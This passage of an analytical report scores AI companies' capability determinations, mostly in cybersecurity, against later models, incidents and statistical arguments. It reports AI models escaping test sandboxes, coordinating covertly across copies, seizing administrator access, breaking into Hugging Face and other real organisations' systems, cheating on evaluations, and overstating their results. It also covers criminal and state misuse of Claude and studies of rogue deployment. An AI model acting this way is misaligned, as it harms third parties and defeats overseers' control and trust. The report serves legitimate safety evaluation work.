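METR could review Anthropic's determinations only because Anthropic shared private data. Anyone can follow the evidence from successor models, because a company that releases a stronger model normally publishes a new determination with it, which can be compared with the earlier one. OpenAI's cybersecurity determinations are the fullest example. In December 2025, OpenAI placed a coding model below its High threshold, and seven weeks later it treated its next coding model as High. In July 2026, it placed a model below Critical, and four weeks later it could not rule out that another model had reached Critical.

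### What a successor can prove

When a model reaches a capability threshold, its predecessor may still have been below it, but by no more than the gain in capability between the two models. If that gain was small, the predecessor was close to the threshold, and a modest elicitation gap in its original tests would mean it had already crossed.

The difficulty is estimating *g*. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model described earlier, releases Heron 2 six weeks after Heron, and Heron 2 breaks into defended networks unaided. If Heron 2 is the same model with one more week of training, Heron was probably close to doing this itself. But if the developer trained Heron 2 from scratch with ten times the computing power, its success reveals little about Heron. A short interval between releases is useful evidence only because it usually means the developer had little time to change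 the model, which isn't true when a company trains two models side by side.

Retesting the old model gives better evidence than any estimate of *g*. If Heron, with more attempts and a better harness, matches Heron 2 on every test they share, then most of the apparent progress came from better elicitation, and Heron's original determination is probably wrong. If Heron still falls well short after the same effort, the determination looks sound.

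Sometimes the successor is only a later version of the same model. The UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI warned that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates. A developer that tests one version and releases another therefore needs some reason to think the determination still applies.

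Later models can also support an earlier determination. If a stronger model fails a serious test, its weaker predecessor would probably have failed too, though new models don't improve at everything. For example, the two GPT-5.2 models that were tested both failed two simulated attacks that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had completed.

When a developer makes a claim about the future, such as that a threshold is far off or that its assessment also covers models it has not yet built, later models provide a direct test of that claim. Uncertainty about the old model does not affect this test.

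### OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity

OpenAI's judgments since late 2025 cover two thresholds.

| Date | Model | Determination | Main reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High | Missed the cutoff on at least one of three tests |
| December 18, 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | Not consistent enough |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | Passed all three tests, so OpenAI could not rule High out |
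| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High, below Critical | Built no complete exploit against hardened software |
| August 7, 2026 | Astra | Critical not ruled out | Preliminary tests and expert assessments |
| September 1, 2026 | Astra | Critical | Broke into a hardened browser and operating system |

The three tests for High correspond to three skills OpenAI found in every past cyber incident that did severe harm. Professional-level hacking puzzles test whether a model can find and exploit flaws. CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications, tests whether it can do so consistently. The Cyber Range, a group of simulated networks, tests whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) calls strong results on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex made too many mistakes to support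 large-scale attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares that model with the one OpenAI treated as High 49 days later.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | Equal | Equal |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, 11 scenarios already in use in December | 8 | 10 |
| Cyber Range, 4 scenarios added in February | 0 | 2 |

The difference of three percentage points on CVE-Bench, the consistency test, is about three attempts out of 102, since OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. If this was the test on which GPT-5.2-Codex fell short, the cutoff was somewhere between 87% and 90%, and the model might have reached it on another run.

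The Cyber Range shows a clearer gain, though half of it comes from the new scenarios. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November, had already completed nine of the 11 scenarios in the December set, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High, beat it by only one. The new scenarios are better evidence of progress. In one, the model has to notice that a server is running an altered program, find a copy, work out how it functions and exploit it. GPT-5.3-Codex did this unaided, while earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI's testers gave them the necessary memory addresses. Because OpenAI had also tested the older models with this hint, it could see which part of the task they couldn't do.

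Results from the security company Irregular suggest a smaller step. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its attempts at simulated network attacks. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 68%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model that OpenAI had not treated as High, succeeded in 100%. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72%, below both older models. Irregular ran it in different software from the other two, which may have lowered its scores. Even so, a reader would not have guessed from these scores alone that a threshold lay between the models.

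So GPT-5.2-Codex was probably close to GPT-5.3-Codex in cyber capability, but it is unclear whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI said only in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" either way and was taking a precaution. The card is the formal determination, so it is the version to score. One result in the card favours the December judgment, because neither GPT-5.2-Codex nor GPT-5.3-Codex solved any of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attacks in which a model must plan several stages and recover from setbacks. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol could solve 7 of 11.

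A model that fails every such scenario probably cannot automate complete attacks on well-defended targets, which is one way to qualify as High. The other is to automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and the two Codex models performed nearly equally on that. The December determination is therefore unresolved. Testing GPT-5.2-Codex again with as much effort as testers now give newer models could settle it.

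OpenAI's forecast is easier to score. In the November card, OpenAI said it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future", and it repeated this in December. When it released GPT-5.2-Codex, it pointed to three sharp jumps in a row on one of its main cybersecurity tests and said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. As far as anyone can tell, the forecast was right. It was also useful, because OpenAI had spent months preparing safeguards that were ready when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. But "near future" has no end date, so it is hard to see what would have proved the forecast wrong.

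### From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human intervention. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) relied mainly on an internal test called VulnLMP to rule this out for Sol. Sol searched for flaws in widely used software, including browsers, for several days at a time with a lot of computing power. It found credible memory flaws and turned some into partial exploits, but never produced a complete one. OpenAI thought Sol's main weakness was judging which leads were worth pursuing. OpenAI's release announcement limited the finding to "the conditions tested" and acknowledged that people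 might use the model in ways benchmarks cannot capture or combine it with other tools.

Irregular's tests supported the conclusion. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that involve finding zero-days in current products, and none of the nine hardest. Its discoveries included a flaw that let read-only users delete data from a widely used database system. Results like these also gave OpenAI positive evidence, which it had lacked in February, that its models had reached High.

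Twenty-nine days after the Sol card, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of testing, it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. It concluded 25 days later that Astra did meet it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which models write exploits for known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that this score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different flaw that it recalled from 2024.

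OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reported that Astra took control of the program much more often than Sol did, used far fewer tokens, and found and exploited two zero-days in the process. In tests led by experts, Astra built a browser attack that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

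The interval since the July determination is short, but the gain looks large, and a larger token budget probably would not have brought Sol level with Astra. Astra scored much higher with fewer tokens, and Sol had already failed VulnLMP with a very large budget. A better harness might have supplied some of the judgment Sol lacked, so some doubt about the determination remains. A human expert could have supplied it too, but the threshold excludes human intervention.

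OpenAI changed its tests, which weakens this comparison. By September it had replaced VulnLMP with public benchmarks and expert-led assessments, so the evidence that Sol was below Critical comes from different tests than the evidence that Astra reached it. Having the same experts test Sol's ability to attack the same browser and operating system would show whether the models differ as much as they seem to. Until somebody does that, whether Sol was below Critical is unresolved, although the available evidence favours that determination.

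The duration claim fared worse. OpenAI opened the July card with the six points it considered most important. They included the finding that the models did not reach Critical and a warning that defenders' advantage "may narrow", but no estimate of how soon a model might reach Critical. That omission mattered because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, not only at release. OpenAI had to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements, and on August 18 it said a significant number of workloads were still paused. Some of the disruption came from a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even allowing for that, OpenAI was much less prepared for Critical in August than it had been for High in February.

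### How quickly a safety margin disappears

A developer that wants a determination to last needs to know how fast capability is growing. AISI estimates this for cybersecurity from time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than the revised trend predicted.

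AISI had checked how much the February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The resulting doubling times ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which made the estimate look stable. This check only measures how well a trend fits the models already tested, so it couldn't show whether later models would follow the trend. The next two did not, and AISI does not know whether they reflect a new, faster pace or a single jump.

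The safety margin, measured as the time until a model reaches the threshold, is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(*T*/*C*), where *C* is the current model's capability and *T* is the threshold. A model at a quarter of the threshold is two doublings away, which is 16 months if capability doubles every eight months and eight months if it doubles every four.

If a developer had measured its model at a quarter of a threshold in November 2025 and planned around AISI's estimate of the doubling time then, it would have expected to reach the threshold in March 2027. Three months later, when the developer still expected to have 13 months, AISI's new estimate was 4.7 months. Two doublings at that rate take 9.4 months from November, so only about six months would have remained, less than half of what the developer expected, although its model had not changed.

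Measurement errors use up the margin in the same way. The larger token budget in AISI's later tests lengthened the best models' time horizon about sevenfold, or 2.8 doublings. If a developer used the smaller budget and measured its model at a quarter of the threshold, the model could be well past it.

Frequent reassessment helps, but less than it used to. Six months can pass between Anthropic's Risk Reports, and in that time capability grows by a factor of 1.7 if it doubles every eight months, or 2.8 if it doubles every four. To stay valid until the next report, a determination would need a margin at least that large, plus an allowance for under-elicitation.

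These calculations treat a threshold as a point on AISI's scale, but no company defines its thresholds that way. AISI's tasks also have no active defenders, and only six of them take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even on the small budget, so AISI can no longer use these tasks to measure the longest task the model could complete. Rapid progress is not limited to these tasks, however. AISI calculates that METR's results on general software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

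### Claims about models that did not yet exist

Two assessments from 2025 were meant to apply to later models as well as current ones. The earlier was METR's study of GPT-5, carried out before OpenAI released the model that August. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the study assessed how far GPT-5 or "near-future models" posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and judged it unlikely that the model was underperforming on purpose. It also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist confirming that nothing about the model would make the test results misleading. METR warned that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

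Less than a year later, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

The finding is compatible with a low risk of catastrophe from the models that followed GPT-5, because a minimal rogue deployment is far from a catastrophe and "plausibly" is a cautious word. But it removes the simplest argument for reassurance, that the models could not start a rogue deployment even if they tried. The warning about the method was sound, though the claim about near-future models is unresolved. That claim is hard to score more exactly because METR's summary does not define how many months or how much progress "near-future" covers.

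In its summer 2025 pilot report, Anthropic assessed sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. It argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and for future models within a stated scope. METR agreed with both claims in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 28, 2025).

A stated scope is better than "near-future" because it specifies which successors the claim covers, but it is harder for outsiders to apply. METR separately determined that Opus 4.1 fell within the scope, partly based on information that Anthropic removed from the public version. An outsider would need the same kind of information to decide whether a later model does too.

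The scope mattered because the argument depended on limits that later models passed. One of Anthropic's main premises was that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. METR thought very expensive supporting software might extend this to about an hour, still far less than sabotage would require. By the middle of 2026, Mythos Preview was completing AISI's longest hacking tasks, which take an expert eight to twelve hours. These tasks cover only cybersecurity, but nobody could reuse the premise for Mythos Preview without much new evidence.

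The pilot report also listed nine routes by which sabotage might lead to catastrophe, including a lasting rogue deployment inside the company. METR agreed that Opus 4 added little risk by that route. Its 2026 finding concerns a smaller version of the same danger, in newer models from Anthropic and three other companies. The finding does not contradict the judgment about Opus 4 and 4.1, but it shows that the judgment could not be assumed to hold for their successors.

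METR had expected this and recommended that Anthropic develop ways to establish an upper bound on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours, since the existing thresholds would soon be too easy. It also asked for more predictions of how new models would perform. These would make a company's judgment much easier to check, because each new model's results would confirm or contradict a specific prediction.

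### Academic findings about older models

Academic papers often make broader claims than any system card. A researcher tests one or two models and concludes that "AI" can or cannot do something, without giving a date after which readers should stop relying on the result. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far the tested models were behind the best ones publicly available at the time. They searched a database of academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

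They ranked models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Anthropic based its own version on. In the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap between the model tested and the best model was 10.45 points, and the gap was growing by 4.07 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5.

The headline figure is probably too high. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full stated when the testing took place. They had to estimate the date for the rest, and an estimate that is too late makes the gap look too large. In the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. But researchers who record their dates may also be more careful about choosing a current model, so the true figure could lie between the two.

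The papers were also vague about which models and settings their results came from. About 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than particular models. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. A reader who sees that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" may be unable to tell that the evidence came from a small, cheap model with its reasoning turned off.

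Gringras and Salahshoor's audit does not show that such conclusions are false, because they did not repeat any of the experiments with better models, and some of the failures might well recur. They also did not confirm a difference in lag between papers with positive and negative findings, so the audit does not show that the lag is specific to papers that report what AI cannot do.

A negative finding can stop being true with the next release, while a positive one tends to hold because newer models can usually do what older ones could. The laboratory trial with novices has this problem, even though it was careful and named its models. A developer can cite it as evidence about o3 or Opus 4. To support a determination about a current model, the developer would also have to show that the newer model gives novices no more help in the laboratory than those did.

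## Incidents and misuse reports after release

Researchers arranged all the trials and retests described so far, but once a company releases a model, criminals and spies also try it, often against targets more realistic than those in any test. Models under test have also attacked real organisations by accident. None of the major incidents of 2025 and 2026 overturned a published determination. This is limited reassurance, because Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold when attackers misused Claude in 2025, and OpenAI had published no rating for the model that did most of the damage in the worst incident.

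### Two campaigns run with Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic announced it had stopped a criminal who was using Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software, to steal data and demand ransoms. The Japan Times (2025) reported at least 17 victims in about a month, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. The criminal had Claude carry out operations on the victims' networks, which Anthropic (2025) considered new.

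In November Anthropic described a more ambitious campaign, which it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. It also reported that Claude often overstated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

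Some security researchers doubted these figures. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that defenders normally use to look for the same attacker in their own systems, so outsiders could not confirm what Claude had done. Some critics also doubted that spies were getting so much more out of Claude than legitimate security testers could.

Even if the estimate is right, it is hard to interpret. If each task would have taken people equally long, an AI share of 80% to 90% means the group needed only a tenth to a fifth of the staff time. But that share doesn't show how much of the skill came from the AI, because an ordinary scanning program also performs most of the actions in many intrusions. The people in this campaign chose the targets and decided when to go further, which may have been the hard part.

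At the time, Claude Code ran mainly on the Claude 4 models, which Anthropic had released in May. Anthropic had concluded in the system card that these models did not show catastrophically risky capabilities in cybersecurity. Its policy listed cyber operations as an area to investigate but set no formal capability threshold that would require stricter safeguards. Without a threshold, nobody can say what an attacker would have had to achieve with Claude to prove the conclusion wrong, so whether it held up is unresolved.

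### Arguing the counterfactual

Even if Anthropic had adopted a threshold like OpenAI's, the extortion campaign would not show that Claude had crossed it, because crossing it depends on how much less the criminal would have achieved without Claude.

The size of the harm suggests that the threshold might be far away. If all 17 victims had received the highest demand and paid it, the total would have been $8.5 million. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, more than ten thousand times as much. That total excludes other costs, such as disruption to health care, but these are unlikely to make up the difference.

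The number of victims supports the opposite conclusion. A model can reach OpenAI's High level by removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and one person attacking 17 organisations in a month might be an example. Claude increased the number of victims by a factor of 1.4 if the criminal could have attacked 12 with ordinary tools, or by a factor of 8.5 if he could have attacked only two. Nobody has published an estimate of how many he could have attacked without Claude.

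Anthropic's safeguards also failed for a time in both campaigns. That is evidence against any claim that releasing the model was safe, but it doesn't show how capable the model was. People can use a weak model with poor safeguards in more crimes than a strong one that its developer monitors closely.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that capability tests cover only part of what determines harm. Attackers adopt a technique if it saves money, lets them attack more people at once, requires less skill or helps them avoid detection. The damage then depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

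Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models could write convincing phishing emails by the end of 2022, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group saw attacks drop suddenly after March 2023 and attributed this to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. If losing free addresses reduced attacks that much, writing the emails was probably never the main obstacle. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledged that criminals might be slow to adopt the technology.

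This is a good reason not to infer harm from a test score, but it applies less well to the campaigns later in 2025. Writing a phishing email is a small, easy part of an operation, while working through a victim's network takes skilled people many hours. A model that can do even part of that work is therefore more likely to ease a real constraint on attackers.

### How Google's threat reports changed

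Google's threat intelligence group has published a series of reports on whether attackers are benefiting more from AI over time, which single cases cannot show. The reports are based on misuse of Google's Gemini models and on malware found elsewhere.

In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, mostly for background research, translation and fixing code. It found that the groups were working faster but had not developed new capabilities. By November 2025 it described a new phase, in which some malicious programs queried a language model while running. One was still experimental. A Russian state group had used another against Ukraine, the first time Google had seen such a program in a live operation. In February 2026 Google reported that attackers were using AI at more stages of their work, but that state-backed groups had still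 not achieved a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat.

In about a year, Google went from reporting that attackers used a chatbot as an office assistant to reporting that they built models into their tools. Part of the change may be because Google looked harder and knew better what to look for. The series also provides little evidence about any one company's determinations. The Russian program, for example, used an open-weight model from Alibaba, so it is not evidence about Gemini. The model also wrote short computer commands that a competent programmer could have written in advance.

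### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The most serious incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The models were supposed to have no internet access, and nobody had asked them to attack a real company. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

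According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible for the incident. Copies of this model, each working on its own task, found a way to leave messages for one another. They divided up the work and combined the computing power of separate test runs, which OpenAI believes let them do much more than one copy could have done alone. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Copies of Sol played a smaller part, repeating one of the attacks and moving some private test data to a public page.

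Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that, in a separate test run, another internal model from the same family as Astra used material left behind by earlier agents to give itself administrator credentials. OpenAI has said that Astra itself was not involved in attacking Hugging Face. This is compatible with the Axios account, which concerns a different model and a different event.

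OpenAI rated Sol High but below Critical on July 9, two days before the models broke into Hugging Face's servers. It had published no rating for Internal Model 1. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several AI safety advocates thought the models had met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, called this the "plain reading" of the framework, because the models had worked for a whole weekend without direction and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the threshold.

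The wording of the Critical threshold leaves OpenAI some room to disagree. One route to Critical requires working attacks "of all severity levels" on "many" hardened, critical systems, and Johnson accepted that the flaws in this case might not have been severe enough. The other requires a new strategy against hardened targets, carried out from start to finish given only a general goal. The models' actions fit that description better, although passwords left exposed on the internet gave them some help.

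Anyone who controls a model can run many copies and let them communicate, so OpenAI would have a poor defence if it also argued that no single copy did all this. By the lower-bound argument, whatever a group of copies can achieve counts towards what the model can do, unless it costs more than any relevant attacker could pay. OpenAI has described the amount of computing as extremely large but has not published the cost.

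OpenAI said in July that it would take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group, but it did not announce a change to either model's rating. On August 7 it still described Sol as High, and it gave a new version of Sol the same rating in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September, it called Astra the first model to receive that rating, so Internal Model 1 had not received it. Yet OpenAI had needed only a few days of testing to say that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. By the same standard, it should have said in July that it could not rule out Critical for Internal Model 1.

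The evidence against Sol's rating is weaker because repeating another model's attack is much easier than inventing one. Internal Model 1 was about the same size as Sol, though, so the incident makes it somewhat more likely that Sol could have gone further with better elicitation. But Sol had failed OpenAI's main test for Critical, so it is still unclear whether its rating was correct.

Other evidence had already suggested much of what the incident showed about capability. OpenAI reported in Sol's system card that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for GPT-5.5. The UK AISI, which ran the test, judged that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended networks if given access and told to attack. Epoch AI pointed out that models had already combined several flaws in similarly complex ways. The July incident was new because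 models did this against a real company, without being given access or told to attack.

### Willingness and containment

The thresholds describe what a model can do, but this incident depended just as much on what the models were inclined to do and how well OpenAI contained them. There were 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The models kept trying when they should have given up. Most of them already had the answer OpenAI's grader checked for, so attacking Hugging Face gained them nothing.

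The July card contained signs of this behaviour. OpenAI found Sol more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, though still rarely. METR detected so much cheating in its tests that it did not trust its estimate of Sol's abilities. AISI saw Sol try to cheat in 12% of samples, and in one case Sol set off a security alert by running code on an outside service. None of this counted towards the cyber rating, because a model inclined to break rules can still be below a capability threshold.

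OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It later found that its standard ChatGPT software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The incident is therefore much better evidence about OpenAI's testing than about what an ordinary customer could have done with Sol.

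OpenAI also had some of the relevant information before it published Sol's rating. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and in June agents used a software flaw to gain administrator rights over a shared service. The people who handled an outage of that service in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI has accepted that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals. If it had recognised them, it would have had good reason to assess Internal Model 1 against the Critical threshold before July 9.

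An older judgment also looks worse after July. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and critics said the company had left out safeguards against the model misbehaving inside OpenAI. Nolan reports that OpenAI said its framework required these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. The July models worked independently for days. This shows that the exemption could not last long, though it does not prove OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex.

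### Anthropic's accidental intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model that Anthropic does not plan to release.

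According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models had not broken out of the test environment. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the tests with it, had left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and for most of each run they treated the real companies as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but decided it was not. The internal model stopped once it worked out that the system was real. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

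The models used only basic techniques in these incidents, such as guessing weak passwords, so the incidents reveal little about the limits of the models and more about how poorly the targets were protected. Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems. Companies usually define their cyber thresholds by attacks on hardened targets. Many real organisations are not hardened, so a model can be below such a threshold and still be able to break into a lot of them.

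Anthropic does not give a cyber rating for any of the three models in its account, so the incidents cannot be scored against one.

| Incident | Model | Determination at the time | Later change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, summer 2025 | Claude 4 generation | No catastrophic cyber capability, but no formal threshold | None | Unresolved |
| Espionage, September 2025 | Claude 4 generation | The same | None | Unresolved |
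| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal Model 1 | None published | None published | Nothing to score |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High, below Critical | None | Unresolved |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | None given in Anthropic's account | None given | Nothing to score |

### When silence is evidence

Most models have not been linked to a major incident, which can seem to support their below-threshold determinations. METR (2026) used this kind of evidence in its review of Claude Opus 4.6, citing the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key domain.

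How much such silence is worth depends on how likely a report would have been if the model did have the capability. Suppose there is a 20% chance beforehand that a model has some dangerous capability. If it does not, there is a 1% chance that somebody will wrongly report that it does, so silence has a probability of 99%. If it does, assume for now that somebody will certainly use the capability, and let *r* be the chance that the use is reported. The probability that the model has the capability, given silence, is then

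0.2 × (1 − *r*) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − *r*) + 0.8 × 0.99]

If real use would be reported 30% of the time, the absence of reports lowers the probability only slightly, from 20% to about 15% (0.14 ÷ 0.932). If real use would be reported 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 2.5% (0.02 ÷ 0.812).

In practice, *r* depends on four steps. Someone has to use the capability, someone else has to notice, they have to work out which model was responsible, and one of them has to tell the public. If each step is 75% likely given the ones before it, *r* is only about 32%. For *r* to reach 90%, each step would have to be about 97% likely.

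The incidents of 2026 show how easily a step in detecting or attributing an intrusion can fail. The earliest intrusions by Anthropic's models date from April, but nobody knew about them until Anthropic looked for them in July, and the two organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing. Hugging Face detected its intruder and announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public didn't learn that OpenAI's models were responsible until OpenAI disclosed this five days later. These intrusions were clumsy, and the models were not working for a criminal with a reason to hide them.

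A capability can also exist for years without anyone using it to do harm, so a lack of attacks does not prove that attacks are impossible. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give the example of adversarial images, which contain small, calculated changes that make an AI system misidentify them. Researchers have known how to make these images since 2013 and have written thousands of papers about them, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which a criminal had used the technique to cause harm in a working system.

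A lack of reports is stronger evidence the longer a model has been released. If a capability has a 10% chance of being reported each month, it has a 27% chance of being reported within three months and a 72% chance within a year. Starting again from a 20% probability that the model has the capability, and keeping the chance of a false report at 1%, three months without a report lower that probability to about 16%, and a year lowers it to about 7%. METR published its review of Opus 4.6 about three months after the model's release.

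But research automation should become public much faster than that. Many people had access to Opus 4.6, and a university team or drug company that had automated its research would have had good reason to announce it. A value of *r* close to 90% is reasonable here even over a few months, so METR was justified in giving some weight to the absence of such announcements.

The argument is weaker for AI companies, where automated research worries people most. A company that had automated much of its own work might not want competitors to know, and Anthropic later removed most of METR's key evidence about Anthropic's acceleration for a similar reason. METR could rely on the absence of reports partly because it also had its own tests and some of Anthropic's private data.

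An absence of reports is very weak evidence that a model can't help with covert weapons work, because few people would attempt such work, those who did would hide it, and it could take longer than the model stays in use. Suppose that if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, there would be a 5% chance of somebody trying within a year, and a 30% chance that the public would hear about an attempt. Then *r* is 1.5%, and a year without reports leaves the probability almost unchanged, at 19.9%. A developer that cites the absence of biological attacks to support a below-threshold determination therefore adds almost nothing to its case.

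## Estimating an error rate from a selective record

A year without reports of harm is weak evidence about one model, but a long series of determinations that nobody has overturned might seem to show that the companies making them are reliable.

| Developer and model | Date | Domain | Later evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1-preview | September 2024 | Biology | Comparison with experts; laboratory trial of newer models | Unsupported; later held up, weakly |
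| OpenAI, deep research | February 2025 | Biology | The same laboratory trial | Unsupported; later held up, weakly |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | AI research | Much higher score for its predecessor on one test | Unresolved |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | AI research | Google's own rescoring, from 0.15 to 0.72 | Unresolved |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Biology | Comparison with virologists; the same trial | Unsupported; later held up, weakly |
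| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Biology | The same trial | Held up, weakly |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 models | May 2025 | Cybersecurity | Extortion and espionage campaigns | Unresolved |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Biology and cybersecurity | Outside review of the method, but no outside repetition | Unresolved |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Cybersecurity | Close scores from a successor treated as High | Unresolved |
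| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI research | Review by METR | Unsupported; later held up on full automation |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3 Instant | 2026 | Biology | No trial of a model this new | Unresolved |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Hugging Face incident; much stronger successor | Unresolved |
| Anthropic, models held on July 15 | August 2026 | AI research | Review by METR | Unsupported |

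The table omits Meta's 2024 conclusion about cyber attacks, which applied no formal threshold, and precautionary ratings such as ChatGPT agent's.

Seven of the 13 rows are unresolved. Five determinations held up, though four were unsupported when the companies made them. None was overturned, and none is known to have lapsed. It is hard to believe that none has lapsed, given how much harnesses and token budgets have improved since 2024. People usually try new tools on new models, so an old determination can lapse without anybody noticing.

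### Conflicting evidence about the same model

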